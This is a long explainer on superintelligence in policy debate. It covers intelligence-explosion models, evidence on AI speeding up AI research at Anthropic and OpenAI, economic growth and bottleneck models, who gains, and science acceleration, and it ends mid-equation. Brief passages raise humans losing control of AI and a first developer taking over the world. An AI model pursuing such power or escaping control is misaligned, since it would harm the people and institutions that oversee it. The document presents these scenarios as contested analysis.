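# Superintelligence in Policy Debate: Economic and Scientific Gains against Military and Power-Balance Risks

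## What superintelligence means and how close it may be

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including science, engineering, strategy, persuasion and the design of new AI systems. For decades, mainly philosophers and computer scientists discussed it, but since 2024 legislators, defence analysts and heads of government have debated it too, usually with the rivalry between the United States and China in mind.

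AI that outperforms people at research and planning could pack decades of technical progress into a few years, raise economic growth far above its usual rate, and give the state that gets it first a large military advantage. A state that expects a rival to gain this lead has reason to be afraid, and may race, sabotage or attack while it still can. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn that humans could lose control of the AI itself, a danger that earlier arms races did not have. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects superintelligence to transform the whole strategic landscape if it arrives, but notes that it may not arrive.

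The argument took about ten years to move from philosophy into policy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set it out in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), including the possibility that whoever built superintelligence first could take over the world. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recast it as a contest between the United States and China in his essay *Situational Awareness*, and urged the United States to win. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which is less capable than the superintelligence Bostrom wrote about.

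### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An AGI could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and debug its software, each about as well as a good professional. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI well above that level. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, the AI Futures Project similarly defines it as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

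Superintelligence depends as much on the breadth of a system's abilities as on their level. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. The best models of late 2026 also lack the necessary breadth, though this is less obvious. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as already superhuman at mathematics and at parts of theoretical physics. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's own agents, working alone, succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run and only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

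An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, so that capability grows faster and faster. For example, a model might help its developers finish the next one in eight months instead of twelve, and that model might help them finish its successor in five. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than they can. Many writers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

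In international relations, the balance of power is the distribution of economic and military strength among states, which shapes what each can force on the others or refuse them. A small country with nuclear weapons can refuse demands from a large neighbour that it would otherwise have to accept. A decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was not a decisive strategic advantage, because it did not push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe and lasted only from 1945 to 1949. A state would have such an advantage if its AI could disable every rival's weapons and keep rivals from replacing them.

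Policy papers often treat AGI and superintelligence as one because they assume the second will quickly follow the first. An AGI could by definition do most of the work of AI researchers, and its owner could run many copies of it, so Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence "may soon follow". If the gap is a few months, the first state to reach AGI will probably also be the first to reach superintelligence, and there is little point in planning for the two separately. If the gap is ten years, rivals have time to copy or steal the leader's technology and societies have time to adapt, a possibility Rendall and colleagues also allow for. Claims that AGI alone would bring global dominance therefore depend on an intelligence explosion, even when they don't mention one.

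An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 has added to the confusion. It requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but leaves existing regulations and contracts alone. It defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already counted as artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises the statute as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined, which is so broad that a program that recommends films probably qualifies.

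When a US agency reports that "Super Intelligence" is raising productivity, it means ordinary AI, and the phrase is not evidence that anyone in government believes superintelligence exists. The accord that technology executives signed on the same day is a separate document (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Hindustan Times attributes the change to branding, an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of the technology. The official meaning may change again, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of today's most advanced systems and to advise whether it should replace the old one.

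### How an intelligence explosion would work

At companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, AI does part of the AI research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting changes to the training process. This produces a better model sooner than people could alone. The better model then does more of the next round of research, or does the same share faster. Small examples of AI helping to improve AI go back years; Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016. People disagree about whether the rounds compound, each making the next one quicker, or whether the gains shrink as the easy improvements run out.

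Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from the usual way of writing this down. Let A stand for the capability of AI. Its rate of growth depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant and r measures the returns. When r equals 1, growth is exponential and A doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1, and less time when r is above 1. With r above 1, A becomes infinite in the equation at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

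Several recent models take r from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory, adding researchers speeds up research, but less than proportionally, because they duplicate one another's work. A parameter λ, at most 1, captures this. Ideas also get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, at a rate β. If A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run on the same chips. With the stock of chips held fixed, Jones's equation then gives r = 1 + λ − β. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger.

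With hypothetical values of 0.6 for λ and 0.4 for β, r would be 1.2, and each doubling would take about 13% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, the entire infinite series would take less than eight years. If the two values were swapped, r would be 0.8, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

Ord thinks this kind of modelling makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. He objects partly to the form of the equation, which allows nothing between exponential growth and a singularity. Under other equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. His more physical objection is that each round of the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time, because experiments have to run and models have to train. Unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards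 zero, there can be no singularity, however large the improvement per round. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle.

Even if the cycle never got shorter than three months, tripling capability in each one would still multiply it by 81 in a year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. The claim is that growth could follow the explosive curve for a while, and that even a short while might cover an enormous range of capability. He also notes that the models borrowed from economics describe AI researchers who become cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer. Since AI could also work on making itself cleverer, he treats these models as something like a lower bound.

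### How much AI research AI now does

The value of r is an empirical question, and AI companies hold most of the relevant data. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, and the index does not measure how fast the research is moving. There was already reason for caution about Anthropic's self-assessments. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it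 is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic has also set itself a threshold based on speed, which is the more useful measure. The threshold is reached when AI accelerates research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point, and that in September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration. Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

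METR then checked this from inside Anthropic, where its researchers worked from 12 August to 29 October with access to staff, data on computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly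 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR itself said the figure might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate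 ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. On the other hand, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck (a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole process) that would stop further progress within twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

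In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own productivity gain far higher, at around twelvefold. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict a doubling for the company. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

OpenAI's figures show agents getting much better at research tasks while overall progress barely quickens. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the company's November figures, agents succeeded alone at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks,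 up from 13%. Some of that rise may only reflect a change in which tasks people give the agents. As for overall progress, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch finds since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher.

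OpenAI also asked its researchers where the ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

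Together, the two companies' data make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, by somewhere between a slight amount and a factor of two. They do not yet show that r is above 1. A company could get one large boost from good coding agents and then find each further gain harder, and for a year or so its record would look just like the start of an explosion. A speed-up that kept growing from model to model would distinguish an explosion from a single boost. Anthropic's figures hint at such growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists estimates of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, and then METR's 1.9 once it had added the unreleased models. But all three lie within METR's margin of error. Sceptics whom Mother Jones summarises make the related point that capability rose in earlier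 years while money and computing power were growing quickly, and that nobody can be sure either will keep growing at that rate.

### When it might arrive

METR's report quickly changed a number of minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote in November that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months the world would face a disaster that killed a very large number of people, or the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones, which collected these remarks, calls an overthrow by May an outlier even among people who work on AI risk, most of whom expect extreme risks within years, not months. The remarks also come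 from a small circle reacting largely to the same redacted document, so they are weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

Mowshowitz shares most of these worries but is more guarded. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance that a system will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complains that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Segal reports that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if model performance keeps improving predictably with scale, as many leaders of the frontier laboratories (the companies that build the most capable models) believe it will.

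Kokotajlo's own forecasts have shifted by years within months. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a scenario with an intelligence explosion in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was his most likely year, although his median had already moved later, to 2028. At the end of December the group's revised model put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, and Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Less than a year later he was back at 2027. He may be right to move with the evidence, but dates that change this much are a poor basis for long-term policy.

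Broader surveys give much later dates. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, produced an estimated 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and experienced forecasters, published a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI. That median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, and would be later without that assumption. The institute's definition of AGI is also demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

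The gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore exists partly because the forecasts are about different things. Kokotajlo's date is for a feedback loop inside a few companies, while the institute's panel was forecasting a machine that outperforms accomplished professionals in every desk job. A loop could start years before such a machine existed, or stop without producing one. But the different definitions don't explain the whole gap, because anyone who expected a full intelligence explosion in 2027 would expect it to produce such a machine soon afterwards. The panel answered in April and May 2026, half a year before METR published its findings.

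## How superintelligence could raise economic growth

The owners of a superintelligence could run as many copies of it as their chips allowed, which would in effect give the economy a large new supply of highly skilled labour. Forecasts of the effect on growth vary widely. The US economy usually grows by about 2% a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise this to 10–15%, and Aschenbrenner has written that 30% or more is possible. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect these predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and answer "probably not". They think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, and even that would be a historic change. Both camps use much the same textbook theory but differ mainly over how much of the economy's work AI could take over and what happens to the work it can't.

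### Why growth could accelerate

Economists describe an economy's output with a production function, of which the most common is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is technology, meaning everything that lets the same people and machines produce more. The exponent α is capital's share of income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets it at 0.4. If the number of workers stays fixed, each doubling of capital then raises output by only about 32%, because there are not enough people to use the extra machines. Lasting growth in income per person has therefore had to come from growth in A.

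AI and robots that can do people's jobs would remove this limit, because companies can build them. Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, a model of the whole path from AI investment to output, describes the change as labour turning into something that an economy can accumulate. Once it has, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, and output doubles too. With full automation the equation shrinks to Y = BK, where K now includes the AI and the robots and B is the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year. The growth rate is then

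g = sB − δ

where s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose an economy invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. If it needs $3.50 of capital for each dollar of annual output, as the US economy does in Korinek and colleagues' model, it grows at about 2%, which is no better than today. If machines become so productive that a dollar of capital yields a dollar of output a year, it grows at 20%. So replacing workers does not guarantee fast growth. Growth also depends on how quickly machines can produce enough to pay for more machines.

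Research adds a second feedback loop. Korinek and colleagues apply Jones's theory of research to the whole economy and write the growth of technology as dA/dt = νR^λ A^φ. R is the amount of research, ν is a constant, λ again allows for duplicated effort, and φ is below 1 because ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, R can't grow much faster than the supply of researchers. If machines did it, R could grow as fast as the economy. More output would fund more research, which would make machines more productive and raise output again. In the fully automated case, the growth rate keeps rising even though ideas get harder to find, because research effort also grows without limit. This process resembles an intelligence explosion but involves the whole economy. It would probably run more slowly, since it includes building factories and power stations as well as training models.

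People who predict "faster growth" may mean very different things. Suppose an economy grows 2% a year, and AI makes it 10% larger after ten years than it would have been otherwise. Growth would be about one percentage point higher during that decade and then return to 2%, leaving only the level of output permanently higher. A permanent move from 2% to 5% growth would be a much larger change, because the economy would double every 14 years instead of every 35. A growth explosion would require the growth rate to keep rising, for example from 2% in one decade to 4% in the next and 8% in the one after.

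Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich would take growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6% a year, and at that rate the country would be a hundred times as rich after thirty years.

### The work that AI leaves unchanged

Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a product, 90 for design and 10 for physical tests. If AI makes design instant, development still takes 10 days. That is 10 times faster, and a better design program would not shorten it further. If design took only 50 of the 100 days, making it instant would double the speed. In general, when a share p of a process becomes instant and the rest is unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1−p).

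Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory to a world in which AI has made all software free. The theory was partly inspired by the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If software were 2% of the economy and everything else had to grow in step with it, free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

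Whether everything else does have to grow in step depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, usually written σ. It measures how readily an economy uses more of what has become cheap in place of what has stayed expensive. At σ = 0 there is no substitution at all, in the way that a car needs four wheels however cheap engines become. Above 1, cheap tasks can stand in for expensive ones so well that the expensive ones never hold up growth. Take an economy in which people do all the work, let AI make a share p of it free, and move everyone to what remains. In the standard model output can then rise by a factor of at most

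(1/(1−p))^(1/(1−σ))

for any σ below 1. At σ = 0 this is the simple rule for a process, with ceilings of 2 when half of the work is free and 10 when 90% is. At σ = 0.5 the ceilings are 4 and 100, and at σ = 0.67 they are about 8 and 1,000. Bottlenecks are real in all these cases, but a small change in a parameter that nobody can measure for future AI moves the ceiling enormously.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), calibrated models of AI-driven growth set this elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how capital has substituted for labour in general. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 and acknowledge that some estimates are below 1 and others above it. For AI research itself, estimates of how well more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power range from not at all to easily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*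 (2026) lists computing power for experiments, for training and for running models among the inputs that could hold back the research loop.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what superintelligence could do without robots. Cognitive occupations account for about 60% of paid work in Korinek and colleagues' model. If AI made all cognitive work free while physical and personal work stayed as it is, output could rise by a factor of 2.5 at σ = 0, or about 6 at σ = 0.5. Spread over fifteen years, that increase would add roughly 6 or 13 percentage points a year to growth, after which the extra growth would stop. A purely cognitive superintelligence could therefore bring a period of double-digit growth without an explosion. For growth to keep accelerating, it would also have to take over physical work, directly or by inventing machines that can.

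Several recent models depend on this condition. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the economy does ever more of that task or each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains that in his 2025 model AI eventually does all such tasks, and the economy then grows in line with its computing power. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) find that automation can make growth explosive only if it removes every weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it will. Moravec's paradox is that walking or handling objects is often harder for machines than playing chess, and the paper assumes that at least some essential physical tasks are bottlenecks. If automating just one of them stays impossibly expensive, people will still have work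 however much computing power there is. That conclusion depends on the assumption, though, and robots may get better.

Jones and Tonetti's results also rest on data from the last forty years or more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that AI may change the parameters they estimate from these data, for instance by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work. The objection is fair, but it doesn't provide new values, and a forecaster who abandons the historical ones has little except judgement to replace them.

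### What the models predict

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined about a dozen arguments for and against economic growth reaching about 20–30% a year, ten times the rate typical of today's most advanced economies. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth at "about even" by the end of this century. Many of the objections they considered were not quantified. For example, people who argue that land, energy or the laws of physics will stop the acceleration rarely show that the limit would bind before growth became explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against placing much confidence in their own estimate, because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

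In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that another acceleration in growth would fit a historical pattern. He points out that growth today is much faster than before the industrial revolution, and that early farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers. He adds that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year, which shows that an economy can build factories and retrain workers at that speed. But those countries could import machines and copy existing methods, whereas a country at the technological frontier would have to invent new ones, so their growth supports his argument only if AI does the inventing.

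GATE is a detailed model of the same logic. Investment buys chips and research, which yield more computing power, and computing power lets AI do a growing share of tasks and do more of each. Part of the extra output goes back into AI. Users choose their own assumptions, so GATE gives no single forecast, but *On Not Feeling the AGI* notes that it can produce growth of around 30% a year.

Some features of Epoch AI's GATE model slow its projected growth. For example, expanding quickly costs extra, and the extra cost grows with the square of the investment. If the parameter for this cost were one year, adding 10% to the capital stock in a year would cost 5% more than the machines' normal price, and doubling the stock would cost 50% more. Other features push the results up. The model has a single planner who invests for the good of society, including in research whose benefits private companies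 could not capture. Epoch AI says this may bias the path of the economy substantially upwards, and an optional setting corrects for it. On the other hand, GATE leaves out research outside AI, so automated science cannot raise general productivity in the model. The most important limitation for a sceptic is that the standard version assumes enough computing power will eventually automate every task. GATE can show how an economy might behave if that happens, but it does not provide evidence that it will.

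At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that within ten years companies would profitably use AI for 4.6% of the economy's tasks and save 14.4% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 0.66% in total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. FT Alphaville quotes him as saying that this was an upper bound, and that it fell to about 0.53% when he allowed for some tasks being harder for AI to learn than those in the early experiments. His estimate predates the agents of 2026 and does not address superintelligence, but it is still useful because Korinek and colleagues apply the same multiplication to their three scenarios for 2030 and get very different answers.

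| Estimate | Share of work done with AI | Cost saving on that work | Rise in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | about 18% | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | about 27% | 3.1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | about 48% | 13.4% |

The savings in the table take into account that labour is only part of the cost of production. The multiplication is exact only for small changes, which is why 30% times 48% gives 14.4%, slightly more than the 13.4% in the last row. Output rises by more than productivity because companies respond by adding machines and data centres. In 2030, output is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, and the economy is growing at 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year.

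Korinek and colleagues get the 15.4% from AI spreading very quickly through office work, which raises the level of output but doesn't set off explosive growth. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. In their model, research funding is a share of the economy's output, so research expands only as much as output does, and the resulting ideas take decades to accumulate. They say this effect is probably a lower bound because they leave out important ways in which research and automation speed each other up. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only about half of today's cognitive work, so none of the three scenarios describes a world with superintelligence.

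These distinctions get lost on the way to policymakers. On 17 October 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that the US economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) notes that he made this conditional on the technology continuing to improve. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* adds that the figure comes from the extreme scenario and is not a prediction, and that the modest and substantial scenarios give $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers implied an economy 8.6% larger in 2030 than without AI, but the survey measures public expectations and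 is not evidence of what AI will do.

Moll and Imas accept that explosive economic growth is possible in theory and that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they doubt the economic assumptions, which would all have to hold at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap, though many may prefer to spend their new wealth on a human nurse or a house in a good location. Firms would need customers for the extra output, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay rare enough not to destroy much of it, and AI would have to automate research. Moll and Imas have also bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

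Their argument is convincing for the next few years, when hospitals, building sites and courts will mostly run as they do now. It is less convincing for superintelligence, which might shorten some of these delays by designing robots or reorganising companies. The main disagreement is about how fast it could do so, and no existing growth model settles that question.

### What the data show so far

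AI has changed individual tasks much more than it has changed finished output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). This fits the bottleneck rule. If coding took a little over a third of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by about 30%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies one likely obstacle, the need for people to check what AI produces. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests another, users' limited time for new software.

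McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures don't rule out later gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that new general-purpose technologies tend to follow a "productivity J-curve", which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes. Firms first spend heavily on reorganising and retraining, little of which appears in the statistics as investment, and the measured gains come later. However, a technology that never pays off would produce the same figures in its early years.

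US productivity has improved, but not dramatically. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter and has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The period since late 2019 began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, so AI can explain at most part of the improvement.

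Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* also cautions that the figures often swing widely between quarters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. In March, it raised the average since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% after finding that Americans had worked fewer hours than it had thought. Acemoglu's estimated effect, about 0.06 percentage points a year, is much smaller than these revisions, so the national data can neither confirm nor refute it.

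In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, another Yale economist, tested national statistics for early signs of a growth explosion, or singularity. These included accelerating productivity, a growing share of income for capital, and a capital stock rising faster than output. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Two of the signs look somewhat more positive now. Productivity growth is up, and labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But labour's share had already been falling for decades before companies used modern AI, and Nordhaus was looking for sustained acceleration, which one better business cycle can't establish.

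Current data are weak evidence against a later acceleration. The three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' work start from the same position in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the figures published so far fit the modest and extreme scenarios about equally well. Data from the next few years should help distinguish the scenarios, because they will show how much work AI does and how much it saves. They will be less useful for predicting the effects of superintelligence. Today's figures describe systems that need human supervision and don't do most physical work, and we can't infer from them how an economy would behave if those limits disappeared.

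### Who would receive the gains

The policy case for superintelligence usually treats growth as a gain for the whole nation. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, urged governments to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" (Fortune, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, 2026). *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) puts inequality first among its eight challenges.

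Wages are the main reason for concern. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes labour as both the economy's key bottleneck and most people's main source of income. Workers earn well when production can't do without them. If AI could do all work, growth would lose its main constraint, but workers would lose their bargaining power. In Restrepo's model, wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. It may therefore be hard to have both explosive growth and broadly rising wages unless governments redistribute the proceeds.

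In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly all the gains go to owners of capital, even though automation is only partial. Capital owners' income in 2030 is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while total labour income is almost unchanged. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower, while pay in all other jobs is 33.6% higher because workers such as electricians and carers become relatively scarce. Unemployment reaches 11.9%. The average wage rises by 9.7%, but that depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. It is 9.2% lower than without AI if capital is slow to expand, and 30% higher if capital expands without limit at today's rate of return.

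A government could in principle compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. No country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. Compensation would also take up much more of the gain in output if AI replaces many workers but saves little on each task and capital is slow to expand, reaching 84% in one such case.

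The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) predicts that data centres will push up energy prices, and that a crash will follow when investors lose faith in the $2.4 trillion that companies are spending on AI infrastructure. The article also argues that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, would raise output by only 20%. If anything, that estimate is generous, since the gain would be about 11% if people wanted these goods and services in fixed proportion to everything else. The article's weaker assumption is that AI would affect only a fifth of the economy, because cognitive occupations account for about three fifths of paid work in Korinek and colleagues' model.

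Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show in a 2024 model that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its developers don't bear all of them. A government will find this hard to do if it expects a rival to adopt the technology quickly.

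## How superintelligence could speed up science and technology

Lasting growth in income comes mainly from better technology, so much of the case for superintelligence depends on how much it could speed up research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, estimated this in detail in March 2025. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that a century of technological progress would probably fit into the ten years after AI matches human researchers. Amodei had made a similar forecast for biology five months earlier, with more attention to what could slow progress.

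### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse first measure research effort, which is all the thinking that goes into research. For people, this is the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. For AI, it is the number of people working remotely who would make the same contribution. An AI system that replaces 1,000 scientists counts as 1,000, whether it consists of 1,000 copies of one model or ten copies of a much cleverer one.

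Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year or more. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, about 600 times the human rate. The estimate multiplies two trends. Larger training runs and better algorithms let the same chips run about ten times as many copies of an AI each year at a given level of ability, and the stock of chips for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year.

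Growth this fast has little effect while AI contributes almost nothing to research, but it would have a large effect after parity, the point at which AI contributes as much research as all the world's roughly ten million human researchers. A year after parity, at these rates, AI would be doing the work of 250 million researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within twenty years.

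More effort does not bring progress in proportion, and they allow for this with a version of Jones's research equation:

(dA/dt)/A = αS^λ A^(−β)

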